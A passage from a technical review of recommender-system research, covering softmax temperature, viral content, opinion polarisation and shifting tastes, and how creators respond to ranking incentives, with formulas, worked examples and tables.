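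It is less clear how an item first gets a lead. With 500 users and a memory of five steps, luck alone would almost never raise an item from its even share of about 5% to 40%. But items near the middle have an advantage because they suit more people. If the feed showed all 21 items equally often to the neutral population, the item at 0 would get about four times as many likes as an item at 1 or −1. In the run at α = 14, users probably slowly collected a handful of items they liked, and items near the middle turned up in more of these collections. By about step 800, one of them probably had enough of a lead for its popularity to make it go viral. The published results don't include the data needed to check this, such as how many items each user had seen by then.

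### Changing the number of items

In the second set of runs, Davidson and Ye kept α at 7 and ω at 0.5 and varied the number of items, *k*.

With only two items, at −1 and 1, the feed got over 90% of possible likes and average watch rates above 90%. It also split each population into two extreme camps. The split is unsurprising given the update rule, which moves a user at 0.2 to 0.73 as soon as they see the item at 1.

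Adding a third item, at 0, reversed the result. The neutral item went viral, and opinions gathered around it. The same happened with sets of five, seven and nine items, which all include one at 0. With four items, the closest to neutral are at −0.33 and 0.33. One item could still go viral, but opinions moved towards its side instead of the centre, so polarisation fell by less. With 11 items, everyone had an item close to their own opinion. The item at 0 was still the most popular in the example run, but it got only 21% of the likes. Adding more items made little difference, even going from 21 to 101.

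These runs are a useful test of the threshold, because *K* is 3.5 throughout and only the number of items changes:

| Items | Smallest *K* that can sustain a hit | Predicted at *K* = 3.5 | What the simulation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | one item dominates | two camps |
| 3 | 2.7 | one item dominates | neutral item went viral |
| 4 | 3.2 | one item dominates | one item could go viral |
| 5 | 3.6 | no hit | neutral item went viral |
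| 9 | 4.4 | no hit | neutral item went viral |
| 11 | 4.7 | no hit | top item had 21% of likes |

The threshold formula correctly predicts that hits need a small catalogue, but it gives a limit of four items, while the limit in the simulation is about nine. The formula also fails with two items because it assumes that users have identical tastes, whereas users at −1 and 1 dislike each other's item so much that popularity can't get them to choose the same one.

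Personal taste probably accounts for much of the gap between four and nine as well. With nine items, a user at 0 would usually like only the five between −0.5 and 0.5. The other four are weaker competitors because the user seldom likes them. For a catalogue of five items, the smallest *K* that can sustain a hit is 3.57, just above 3.5. With 11 items, the same user would usually like seven, which raises the smallest *K* to about 4.1, so no hit is expected. This correction is crude, since the weaker items still get some of the exposure, but it moves the predicted limit to about the right place.

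### Changing the weight and memory of popularity

Davidson and Ye then fixed α at 7 and *k* at 11 and varied the popularity weight from 0 to 1.

Below ω = 0.5, the feed mostly followed each user's own history, and polarisation and radicalisation rose, especially in the neutral population. The feed's behaviour changed quite suddenly at about 0.5, and above that both measures fell well below their starting values. The average watch rate settled at about 50%, the share of an item at 0 that every user watches, so Davidson and Ye infer that a neutral or nearly neutral item was going viral in every run. Likes also rose, because opinions had moved so close to the viral item that nearly everyone liked it. A platform would have judged this feed better by likes but worse by watch time.

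The threshold for 11 identical-taste items is 4.7, which corresponds to a popularity weight of 0.67 at α = 7. Counting only the seven items that a neutral user would usually like lowers that weight to 0.58. In the simulation, hits appeared at weights of about 0.6 and above, so the corrected weight again fits better.

Finally, they varied the popularity weight ω and the memory δ together and plotted the top item's share of all likes. In both populations, one item went viral when the memory was a single step, but with any longer memory on their grid this required ω above 0.5, and the required ω rose with the length of the memory.

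The last of these patterns fits the earlier point that a longer memory makes accidental hits rarer. A formula for steady shares can't capture it, since memory affects how quickly the shares change and not where they settle. The result for a memory of one step is harder to explain. Davidson and Ye suggest that the feed locks onto whatever was most liked at the first step, but with *K* at 3.5 or below and 11 items, such a lead ought to fade. Their explanation also can't apply when ω is 0, because popularity then plays no part in the score and the length of the memory makes no difference. The grid goes from a memory of 1 to about 11, skipping the value of 5 used in all the other runs, so we can't tell which of the two that value more closely resembles.

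### How far to trust the peak at 14

The evidence that hits depend on ω is much stronger than the evidence that they peak at a middle α. Davidson and Ye plotted the top item's share against ω and δ, but never against α. Their evidence for a peak at a middle α is one run with a hit at α = 14, one run without a hit at α = 18, and the dip in the two opinion measures at α = 14.

The dip is an indirect sign, and a small number of runs could produce it. Suppose radicalisation normally rises by 40% at some setting but falls by 97% in runs with a neutral hit. If only five of the 50 runs had a hit, the average rise would drop from 40% to 26%. The wide confidence intervals at α = 14 suggest such a mixture, and Davidson and Ye say that the hit did not occur in every run, but not how often it did. A hit at 0.4 would pull opinions together without pulling them to the centre, so it would show up less clearly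 in the average squared opinion. Hits at other values of α could therefore have gone unnoticed.

However, the dip came back at the same α when they repeated the sweep with users who are hard to sway, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one set of runs. This repeated result is the paper's best evidence that something does happen at α = 14.

The top item's share of likes would also have to be measured over the right period. In the example run, the hit was getting almost every like by the end, but it took off so late that its share over the whole run was probably about a quarter. That is hardly more than the 21% that the neutral item got in the run with 11 items, and Davidson and Ye describe that item as nowhere near as viral. A share measured over the last 100 steps would easily separate the two cases.

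A bigger doubt is whether the runs were long enough. Davidson and Ye chose 1,000 steps because preliminary runs had mostly settled down by then, yet the hit at α = 14 appeared only after about 800. If the time to take off depends mainly on how often users see something new, it should increase about 2.6 times with each rise of 2 in α, to about 2,100 steps at α = 16 and 5,500 at α = 18. These figures may well be too high, since the tipping point also gets lower as α rises. Even so, the feed at α = 18 might also have produced a hit in a longer run, in which case 14 is only the highest tested setting at which hits appear within 1,000 steps. Running the same code for 10,000 steps would test this, as would starting a feed at α = 18 with one item already dominant to see whether it stays dominant.

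The number 14 also depends on starting unseen items with a like score of zero. If the model started them at 0.5, a locked-in user at α = 18 would see something new about once in 31 steps instead of once in 290. That is more often than at α = 14 in the published version, so any peak would probably move to a higher α. The range would also change with the popularity weight and the number of items. Davidson and Ye leave to future work a formula, in terms of α, *k*, ω and δ, for when content goes viral.

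The paper's more hopeful conclusion, that viral content reduces polarisation, depends on which items can go viral. Davidson and Ye report that every hit in their simulations was neutral or nearly so, and they expect that an extreme hit would radicalise users instead. Several features of the model favour neutral items. Most users in the neutral population start near the centre, neutral items are acceptable to both sides, and even users who disagree with a neutral item watch half of it and move towards it. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that the watch rule treats neutral items oddly, because someone with no strong view watches only half of a video that matches their view perfectly. They also point out that their popularity score counts everyone's likes together, which probably prevents two groups from having separate hits.

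Davidson and Ye list comparison with real-world data as future work. "Viral" means something different in the simulation than on a real platform, because the simulated feed can show a user the same item any number of times and the user never tires of it. In the run at α = 14, the average user must have liked the winning item about 200 times in the last 200 steps, which nobody does with a single video. The items are easier to understand as positions in a debate, each with an endless supply of new videos supporting it. On that reading, the feed settles on one position for everyone.

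## When users' tastes move toward what they are shown

Most of the models discussed so far treat a user's taste as fixed, so a score is an estimate that further responses will correct. The feed that Davidson and Ye simulated was an exception, because its users' opinions moved towards whatever they saw. If real tastes move this way, the selection rule helps create the demand that the recommender later measures.

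Suppose a user's scores are 0.3 for cookery and 0.2 for football. Each video moves the score for its own subject a tenth of the way towards 1 and the other score a tenth of the way towards 0. If the recommender happens to show this user ten football videos in a row, the football score rises to 0.72 and the cookery score drops to 0.10. Even a recommender with perfect information would now choose football.

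Overestimates can therefore last too. Showing an overrated video corrects its score if users' tastes are fixed, but if their tastes move, the extra showings may make them like the video as much as the system predicted.

When users' tastes move toward what they are shown, showing everyone the same item makes their tastes more alike, which makes a hit easier to sustain. If each user keeps seeing something different, their tastes move apart and a single hit becomes less likely.

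### Three ways for a taste to move

Curmei and colleagues built three effects from psychology into a simulated user. The user's taste *x* and each item *v* are lists of numbers, one for each feature of the content. To get the user's rating of an item, the model multiplies the matching numbers, sums the results and adds some noise.

Mere exposure is people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Each item pulls the taste towards itself, whether or not the user enjoyed it:

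$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\gamma\,(v-x)$$

At γ = 0.1, seven showings of the same item close about half the gap. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra showing of a product raised its attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what has brought rewards and avoid what has brought punishment. Here the pull depends on surprise, *q*:

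$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\gamma\,|q|\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(q)\,v-x\big),\qquad q=\arctan(\text{rating}-\text{expected rating})$$

The expected rating is an average of past ratings, weighted towards recent ones. A pleasant surprise moves the taste towards the item, and a disappointment moves it towards the item's opposite. (The printed formula for *q* reverses the subtraction, which would attract users to whatever disappointed them, but the paper's description matches the version here.) Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is the hardest to apply to recommenders, because research on conditioning concerns behaviour rather than preferences.

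Hedonic adaptation is the return of feelings to a baseline, *b*, whatever the feed shows:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\gamma\,(b-x)$$

In another cited experiment, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in.

### What a higher α does to the simulated user

Curmei and colleagues simulated one user at a time, with 1,000 items described by two features or 5,000 items described by eight. The recommender kept an estimate of the user's taste, used it to score the items, showed one and adjusted the estimate after each rating. The main patterns also appeared when the recommender knew the user's taste exactly, so they don't come from estimation errors.

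The inverse temperature, α, ranged from 1 to 5, measured relative to the size of the estimated taste. These values aren't directly comparable with Davidson and Ye's range of 2 to 20, because the scores are on a different scale. If the items' features have a standard deviation of 1, the best match among 5,000 items gets about 0.5% of the showings at α = 1, 16% at α = 3 and half at α = 5.

Under mere exposure, uniformly random selection leaves the user's taste weak, because the items pull it in different directions and their effects mostly cancel out. Greedy selection makes the taste settle on one item, which the feed then keeps showing. Under softmax, the taste keeps moving among the items. It moves faster and stays weaker at α = 1 than at α = 3.

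Engagement rises with α, and it rises more when the mere-exposure effect is stronger. Part of the rise comes from better matching, which would happen even with fixed tastes. The rest comes from a change in the user's taste, because a higher α shows items further out in the direction of that taste, and seeing them strengthens it. With normally distributed features, doubling α from 1 to 2 would roughly double the engagement of a user with fixed tastes. For a user subject to mere exposure, whose taste would also strengthen, engagement would rise three- or fourfold. A platform that tested the two settings would see the total rise but not how much came from each cause.

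At α = 4, the best match would get about a third of the showings at any one moment. The entropy of what the user consumed could still be high, because the simulation measures it over time. The narrow selection shifts with the user's taste, so the user eventually sees many different items.

Operant conditioning instead produces a cycle, which is easiest to follow under greedy selection. The first item exceeds the user's expectations, so the user's taste for it grows and its ratings rise. Expectations then rise to match, and a small random dip in the ratings becomes a disappointment. This weakens the taste, which lowers the next rating and disappoints the user again, until the user has almost no preferences left. Once expectations fall far enough, some item exceeds them and the cycle starts again. With softmax, a higher α makes the swings larger and more frequent. Curmei and colleagues know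 of no such swings in the psychological literature and suggest that a flaw in their formula may be causing them.

Hedonic adaptation alone returns a user's taste to its baseline at any α. Combined with the other effects, it limits how far tastes move, but the limit may be slight. With mere exposure at γ = 0.1 and adaptation at 0.01, the taste of a user who sees only one item still ends up 91% of the way from the baseline to that item.

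### Beating softmax by steering the user

With fixed scores, no rule can achieve more entropy than softmax for the same expected engagement. Curmei and colleagues show that this is no longer true when tastes move. Their alternative, softmax with momentum, uses the usual softmax weights but only for items that lie in the direction the user's estimated taste last moved.

For a user with fixed tastes, this method does worse than softmax, as the theorem implies, because it excludes good items for no benefit. But under mere exposure at γ = 0.1, it achieved higher engagement and higher entropy than ordinary softmax.

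The recommender keeps both engagement and entropy high by keeping the user's taste moving in the same direction. In the version with two features, the taste circles through the whole range of content. At each point, the feed shows items that suit the user's current taste, so engagement stays high. Over a full circuit, the user sees a bit of everything, so entropy is high too. A feed could get a similar result by shifting a user's main interest from football in January to gardening in February and chess in March.

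Curmei and colleagues consider this deliberate steering undesirable, though it registers as an improvement on both of the usual measures. It could also mislead anyone measuring virality. If a feed steered all its users through the same cycle of subjects at the same time, one subject might dominate each month while the yearly totals looked even.

### Why two opinion models disagree

Two models of opinion seem to reach opposite conclusions about moving tastes. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, recommendations usually make a user's opinion more extreme. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, find that recommendations can change individuals a great deal while the distribution of opinions stays the same. Both use the same rule for how an item *v* changes an opinion *x*:

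$$x_{\text{new}}=a\,x_{\text{start}}+b\,x+c\,v,\qquad a+b+c=1$$

The weight *a* ties users to their starting opinion, *b* to their current one, and *c* sets the influence of the new item.

Rossi and colleagues simulate one user and two kinds of article, at −1 and 1. The user is more likely to click on an article that agrees with them, but every headline influences them, clicked or not. The recommender is epsilon-greedy, so it usually shows the side with the higher click rate so far. If it picks at random a fraction ε of the time, the user's average opinion in the long run is

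$$\frac{a\,x_{\text{start}}\pm c\,(1-\varepsilon)}{a+c}$$

The sign depends on which side the feed settles on. The paper's ε is half of the one used here, so its usual value of 0.05 means that 10% of picks are random. In one of the paper's examples, *a* and *c* are equal and the user starts at 0.3. With 10% random picks, the formula gives a final opinion of 0.6 or −0.3, depending largely on luck in the early clicks. With entirely random picks, it gives 0.15.

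For a user who starts at 0, with *a* equal to *c*, randomness affects opinion and clicks as follows:

| Random picks | Average distance from 0 | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 56% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

For this user, the shift in opinion is proportional to 1 − ε, while the gain in clicks over random selection is proportional to (1 − ε)². Making half of the picks random therefore halves the shift but removes three quarters of the gain.

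Lanzetti and colleagues simulate a whole population and let items take any position on a continuous scale. Their recommender recommends a random item at the start and then at regular intervals. In between, it repeats the item that has done best so far.

Suppose the recommender never explores again after the first item. Each user then keeps getting the same randomly chosen item and moves towards it. If the items have the same distribution as the users' starting opinions, and users have no lasting tie to those opinions (*a* = 0), the final distribution of opinions is identical to the starting one. With normally distributed opinions, the typical user has still moved by 1.4 times the population's standard deviation, but a survey that compared only the two distributions would show no change.

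The models disagree mainly because the available content differs. When both have equal *a* and *c*, no exploration after the start, and a population centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation falls to 0.21 if the items match the population. It rises above 0.5 if every item is at −1 or 1, because the items are then at least as extreme as the users and pull them outwards. The number of users matters much less, since users don't influence each other in either model.

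Lanzetti and colleagues' result also depends on a small *a*. In their larger set of simulations, the settings that changed individuals most changed the distribution of opinions least, but this pattern faded as *a* rose. The items in those simulations also roughly matched the users' starting opinions, with standard deviations of 1 and about 1.15 respectively. In another example, where opinions started evenly spread from 0 to 2 and the items centred on 0, the whole distribution of opinions shifted towards the items.

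How often the feed explores also affects where users' opinions settle. If every recommendation is random, each user averages over many items and ends up nearer the middle. With *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.2, the final spread of opinions is a third of the spread of the items. Occasional exploration has a much smaller effect, because a new item replaces the old one only if it is closer to the user's current opinion. With items spread evenly from −1 to 1, a user who has moved to within 0.05 of their usual item will switch after only about one trial in 20. High α locked in Davidson and Ye's users in much the same way, although neither model uses softmax.

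### How much random items help

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that respond to inputs. In its example, opinions run from 0 to 1, and the feed shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Two groups, one starting between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 0.7, drift to opposite ends of the scale. The feed again uses only extreme content, and in this model nothing pulls users back toward their starting opinions.

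They then replace a fraction ε of the recommendations with items drawn uniformly from the whole scale. This keeps opinions away from the extremes, but only modestly at ε = 0.2. The average recommended item is then at 0.9 for the upper group and 0.1 for the lower one, and the groups' average opinions settle near those values in the long run, provided few users cross the midpoint. The gap between the groups therefore grows from about 0.2 to about 0.8, compared with 1 without the random items.

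De Pasquale and colleagues also find in simulations that engagement falls as ε rises. They assume engagement is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the item's position, so even a user at 0.3 engages more with an item at 1 than with an item at 0. A feed that maximised engagement would show everyone content at 1, and the two groups would converge. The size of the trade-off in this example is therefore not much of a guide to a real feed.

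They suggest choosing the different items more carefully, by requiring a minimum share for each viewpoint and picking the most relevant items within it. For example, a football fan might hear an opposing political view from a footballer. If scores fall with distance from the user's own view, lowering α would, unlike either method, add mostly nearby views at first and opposing ones only when α is very low.

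### What data would test these models

All these results come from theory and simulation, and the evidence from real people is only partly consistent with them. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, studied 125,000 users of a music streaming service who each came across at least one newly released song 40 times within two months. The chance that a user played a song for at least 30 seconds rose until about the 12th exposure, then fell. For classic rock albums, which most users probably knew already, it fell from the start.

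Curmei and colleagues' formula for mere exposure has no such peak, so it can't describe a user who gets tired of an item. The fitted curve rises only from about 79% at the second exposure to just under 80% at the peak, then falls to about 75% at the 40th, though Sguerra and colleagues note that it doesn't capture the shape exactly. Most of these listeners were probably fans already, so their interest had little room to grow.

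Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether tastes stay fixed for even half an hour. They paid people to read and rate 50 comics, ten from each of five series. One group of 40 read the series in rotation, and another of 38 finished each series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so fixed tastes should have produced similar average ratings. On a nine-point scale, rotation raised ratings by 0.57 points for a liberal political series, 0.45 for a conservative one and 0.29 for a family one. The other two series showed no clear difference.

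This suggests boredom more than mere exposure, but daily comic readers gave higher ratings when each series came in one block. The order may also have affected ratings because people compared each comic with the one before it, without changing anyone's taste. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they don't account for correlation between ratings from the same person.

In a larger experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The two feeds differed in many ways, so we can't infer from this result what changing α would do.

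A direct test would randomly assign people to several values of α and follow the same individuals for months, since the overall distribution of tastes could stay the same even if individual tastes changed a lot. The platform could periodically ask everyone to rate the same randomly chosen items, because clicks on recommended items also depend on which items α leads the feed to show. Under mere exposure, ratings should rise for items similar to those the feed has been showing. Regular swings in the ratings would fit Curmei and colleagues' version of operant conditioning. Returning everyone to the same feed afterwards would show whether people drift back to their original tastes, as hedonic adaptation implies.

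The groups would also need to see similar numbers of items. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulated networks of 100 users played by language models, and all four types of recommendation it tested increased polarisation. But recommendations also gave users more posts to read, and the increases were smaller when every version of the simulation stopped after the same number of exposures.

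## How the setting changes what creators make

The 21 items in Davidson and Ye's simulated feed kept the same stances regardless of how well they did, whereas creators on a real platform watch their view counts and adjust what they make. In 2018, the head of BuzzFeed complained that a change to Facebook's main feed was boosting junk and divisive content, and negative political messaging in Poland increased after the same change.

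*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) starts from these cases and treats creators as players in a game. The usual prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own.

### The exposure game

As in Curmei and colleagues' simulations, each user and each video is a list of numbers, one per feature. The recommender scores a video for a user by multiplying their numbers feature by feature and adding the results. Creators can choose any features, but the squares of a video's numbers must add up to 1, so creators can't raise their scores without limit. The feed divides each user's attention among the videos by softmax, and every creator tries to get as much exposure as possible. The paper uses the temperature itself, τ, so α is 1/τ. Here α reflects both deliberate randomness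 and anything else that sends some views to lower-ranked videos, such as users scrolling past the first one.

Suppose half of the users like only football and half like only cookery. Ten creators each make one video, which can be about football, cookery or an even mix. A football video scores 1 with football fans and 0 with cookery fans. An even mix scores about 0.71 with everyone, because the squares of a video's two scores must add up to 1.

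Each of the ten creators gets 10% of the exposure if they all make the mix, or if five make football videos and five make cookery videos. The table shows the share one creator would get by changing what they make while the others stick to each pattern.

| α | One specialist among nine mixed videos | One mixed video among nine specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 8.2% |
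| 5 | 16.4% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 33.8% | 1.2% |

At α = 1, specialising doesn't pay and mixing does, so creators end up in the middle. At α = 10, the incentives are reversed. At α = 2, neither move pays, so either pattern would last. (If creators could choose any proportions, the all-mixed pattern would already break down at an α of about 1.8, because a slight lean towards one subject would pay.)

A specialist gains 0.29 in score with one group and loses 0.71 with the other. When α is low, exposure changes roughly in proportion to the score, so the specialist loses more exposure than it gains. When α is high, the specialist still can't lose more than the 10% share it had of the second group, but its share of the first group can rise much further, reaching 68% at α = 10.

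### When everyone makes the average video

Hron and colleagues prove a general version of the low-α result. With *n* videos and a small α, a video's chance of being shown to a user is approximately

$$P(i)\approx\frac{1}{n}+\frac{\alpha}{n}\,(s_i-\bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score of all the videos with that user. When we average this over all users, a creator's exposure depends on how well the video scores on average, which is the same as how well it would score with a user of average tastes. So the best choice is a video aimed at the average user.

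By the theorem, for any small number ε, once α is low enough, no creator can gain more than εα of the exposure by leaving that position. The creators are then in a near-equilibrium. The result requires that users' tastes don't average to zero.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. At α = 0, every video gets the same exposure whatever it contains, so any set of videos is an equilibrium. Hron and colleagues show that as α falls, the changes that would still gain a creator exposure lie closer to the average, but the gain from being there shrinks too. In the example at α = 1, a football specialist surrounded by mixed videos loses less than one percentage point of exposure, which someone who loves football might easily accept.

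At high α, there may be no stable set of videos. Suppose three users have tastes that point in directions 120 degrees apart, and two creators compete under greedy selection. Wherever one creator places a video, the other can place one between the two users farthest from it and win both. Each creator can therefore get at least two thirds of the exposure by moving. They can't both have two thirds at once, so at least one of them can always gain by moving.

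The same can happen under softmax. If football fans outnumber cookery fans two to one and there are two creators, the only possible equilibrium is for both to make the average video, which gives each 50%. But at α = 20, a creator who switched to pure football would get 59%, so there is no equilibrium. One always exists if creators may choose at random among several kinds of video, though it is less clear what that would mean for a creator with a reputation to keep.

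With four creators and two equal groups, a stable pattern can exist in which two creators specialize in each group, and each places their video slightly towards the other group's taste. Hron and colleagues call this shift protective positioning. At α = 4, it is only about 2 of the 90 degrees between the groups.

### An audit with film ratings and listening records

Platforms usually test a change on some users and compare them with the rest. This is a poor way to measure how creators respond, because the same video reaches users in both groups and creators take time to adapt. Hron and colleagues suggest computing the game's equilibria before launch instead.

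Experiments tested this with film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and listening records from 13,698 users of LastFM, a music service. Two kinds of recommender were trained on each dataset, with 3 or 50 features, and 10 or 100 creators were added. The creators then repeatedly made small changes that increased their exposure, at α = 1, 10 and 100.

At α = 1, all the creators converged on a single point, whatever the number of creators or features. At higher values of α, they formed smaller clusters or stayed apart. Some of these clusters may come from the method. All the creators move at once, so two who land on the same point calculate the same next step and never separate. The method also finds only positions where no creator gains from a small change, so a creator might still gain from a large one.

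The average taste of an unbalanced audience leans towards the majority, and the audit found some signs of this. Men made up 71% of the MovieLens users, and recommenders with 50 features gave a stronger reward to films that favoured men than recommenders with 3 features did. On LastFM, one of the two recommenders gave music typical of male artists a significant advantage when α was low.

Creators in this model know every user's tastes and can place a video exactly where they want. Real creators have to guess tastes from view counts, so they would probably move towards these positions slowly, if at all.

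### Paying for engagement instead of exposure

*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) assumes that creators care about both how many users they reach and how much those users engage. For each user, a creator earns the probability that the user is shown the video multiplied by the user's score for it. Showing the video to someone who scores it at 0.8 is therefore worth four times as much as showing it to someone who scores it at 0.2.

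The game also changes what creators can make. A video's numbers can now add up to at most 1, whereas before this limit applied to the sum of their squares. An even mix of football and cookery therefore scores 0.5 with each group instead of 0.71, which discourages mixing even if creators are still paid for exposure. Under the new limit, the lone specialist in the α = 1 row of the first table would get 10.9% of the exposure instead of 9.1%. So the change in payment is only part of the reason this game produces specialists.

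The main theorem says that in any equilibrium, each creator puts everything into a single feature. If a video scores *x* with a user, and *S* is the combined softmax weight of its rivals, the creator earns

$$\frac{x\,e^{\alpha x}}{e^{\alpha x}+S}$$

from that user. If this curve bends upwards, a mixed video earns less than the average of what the pure videos would earn, so at least one pure video does better.

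The curve always bends upwards when α is 2 or less. At higher values, it can bend downwards for a creator who already gets most of a user's exposure. The softmax proof excludes this case by assuming that the rivals' combined weight exceeds the creator's own, which the theorem's statement doesn't mention. Acharya and colleagues expect this assumption to hold when there are many creators, which seems reasonable for their main experiments with 100 creators. The assumption is less safe with few creators at α = 100. Their search for equilibria also tests only single-feature videos, so it would miss any mix of features that did better.

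Single-feature videos don't guarantee variety, since all the creators could choose the same feature. Whether they do depends on α. Suppose 60% of users like only football, 40% like only cookery, and ten creators choose one subject each:

| α | Football creators | Cookery creators | Average engagement per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.73 |
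| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Greedy | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |

At α = 0.4, the feed shows a lone cookery video to so few cookery fans that its creator earns less than even the tenth football creator. At α = 1.8 and above, the creators divide in the same proportions as the users.

Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with user tastes from MovieLens, 100 creators and 15 features. They varied α, the inverse temperature, from 0.01 to 100. At α = 0.01, all the creators chose the most popular feature. They began to split between features at about α = 0.1 and were most specialised at α = 100. At α = 0.1, even a perfect match is only 1.1 times as likely to be shown as a complete mismatch, so the early split probably means that some features were almost equally popular. In artificial data with very unequal features, specialisation began at a higher α.

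Creators and users both did best at α = 100. Their best setting has to be the same, because the model counts the same engagement as both the creators' earnings and the users' benefit. The settings ranked in the same order on data on Amazon music ratings and clothing rentals. In both datasets, showing videos in proportion to their scores beat softmax at every setting except α = 100.

### Why a low temperature looks best

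Acharya and colleagues take these results as an argument for low temperatures (a high α). But the model assumes that the recommender knows every user's tastes exactly and that those tastes never change. The recommender therefore can't learn anything from a random choice, which can only show people videos they like less.

The last two rows of the table have the same videos, and engagement rises from 0.88 to 1.00 only because the feed matches them to users perfectly. A real recommender has errors to correct, and a high α would make some of them last. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a high α attracts more varied videos if the scores are right.

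The search for an equilibrium also failed more often under very greedy rules. On the MovieLens data, it succeeded in all 360 runs for α up to 10, in 342 at α = 100, and in 269 under greedy selection. Creators on a greedy feed might keep changing what they make, although a failed search doesn't prove that no equilibrium exists.

### How much competition can cost users

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines how far competition can push creators away from the videos that would serve users best. The platform lists the *K* best matches for each user, with no randomness. The user then picks one by softmax, because each video's appeal also depends on things the platform can't predict, such as mood. The randomness comes from the users' choices, so the results don't apply directly to α.

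If creators are rewarded for engagement, competition between them reduces users' total benefit by at most half, compared with the most it could be if one planner chose every creator's videos. This maximum loss shrinks as the list gets longer or users' choices become less predictable. The limit holds even if creators never reach an equilibrium, provided they learn reasonably well from trial and error (with a small allowance for mistakes along the way).

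The simulated losses below are the worst of ten random cases with five creators. Noise measures how unpredictable users are, on the same scale as scores from 0 to 1.

| Videos listed | Noise | Largest possible loss | Worst simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 46% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 34% | 2% |

These simulations have five creators, so a list of five has room for all of them, which makes the simulations an easy test of longer lists. But with MovieLens tastes and lists of five, the loss was only about 2% even with 100 creators.

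Yao and colleagues conclude that no other rule, including a random one such as Plackett-Luce, could do much better than listing the best matches. This is true for very long lists, but the limit improves only with the logarithm of the list length, *K*. With 35 videos and noise of 0.1, users could still lose 39% of the maximum to competition, which leaves plenty of room for another rule to do better.

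What creators are rewarded for matters more. If they are rewarded for exposure instead of engagement, the loss can come arbitrarily close to total when the list has one item or users' choices are fully predictable. In the worst case, one group of users accepts anything but enjoys little of it, while another group wants something that only a few specialists can make. Because the specialists are rewarded for exposure, they make bland videos for the first group.

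### Quality when the platform is still learning

Creators also choose how much effort to put in. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that judges creators by their past videos, because it must recommend each new video before anyone has responded to it. The platform adds up each creator's past scores, multiplies the total by a learning rate η and applies softmax. It also gives a fraction γ of recommendations to creators at random.

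A good video therefore pays off only through later recommendations, and creators value later rewards less. If a reward one step later is worth ρ times as much as one now, and effort costs effort to the power *c*, then in equilibrium

$$\text{effort at step }t\le\left(\eta_{t+1}\,(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^{1/(c-1)}$$

Standard learning methods reduce η in proportion to 1/√*t*. With η equal to 1/√*t*, ρ = 0.9, *c* = 2 and no random recommendations, the limit on effort is about 0.09 after 10,000 steps and 0.009 after a million. Giving a fifth of the recommendations to random creators would lower each limit by a fifth, because that exposure doesn't depend on quality.

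A falling η can make the feed greedier, unlike a falling α, because η multiplies a total score that keeps growing. Measured against a creator's average score, the inverse temperature is η*t*, which rises from 10 after 100 steps to 1,000 after a million. The feed increasingly favors creators with higher averages, but each new video changes a creator's average less, so a platform can be nearly greedy and still give creators little reason to try.

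Hu and colleagues' remedy is to stop recommending any creator whose quality falls below a threshold. With ten creators and the same numbers, a threshold just under 0.30 keeps every creator's effort at that level until the last step. But this version assumes the platform sees the exact quality of every video, including those it never showed. If the platform had only a few noisy likes to judge by, a permanent ban would remove good creators who had been unlucky.

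### How much creators make

A high α can also lead creators to make fewer videos. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024, with co-authors at Meta) models creators who choose how many videos to make while their subject and quality stay fixed. A creator's share of a user's attention is proportional to the number of videos times exp(α × score).

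They prove that when all users have the same tastes, satisfaction always rises with α, while total output falls once α is high enough. Suppose two creators have the same cost per video, and one's score is 0.1 higher. Total output is greatest at α = 0 and falls to 63% of that level at α = 14, 42% at α = 20 and 3% at α = 50. At high α, the leader gets nearly all the exposure without making more, and the other creator can't catch up by making more.

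In simulations with 200 creators and 1,000 users, Yao and colleagues searched for the α that maximized satisfaction plus half of output. Starting from α = 100, they raised this total by more than 20%, mostly by lowering α for users who liked many creators about equally. The result depends on counting every extra video as a benefit, which is questionable for a platform that already has far more videos than anyone can watch.

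They also cite two studies of real video platforms. In one, creators who received extra exposure made more videos with no drop in quality. In the other, recommending popular videos increased viewing but could reduce production. Both fit the idea that exposure motivates creators, but neither varied α.

### More even exposure, more similar videos

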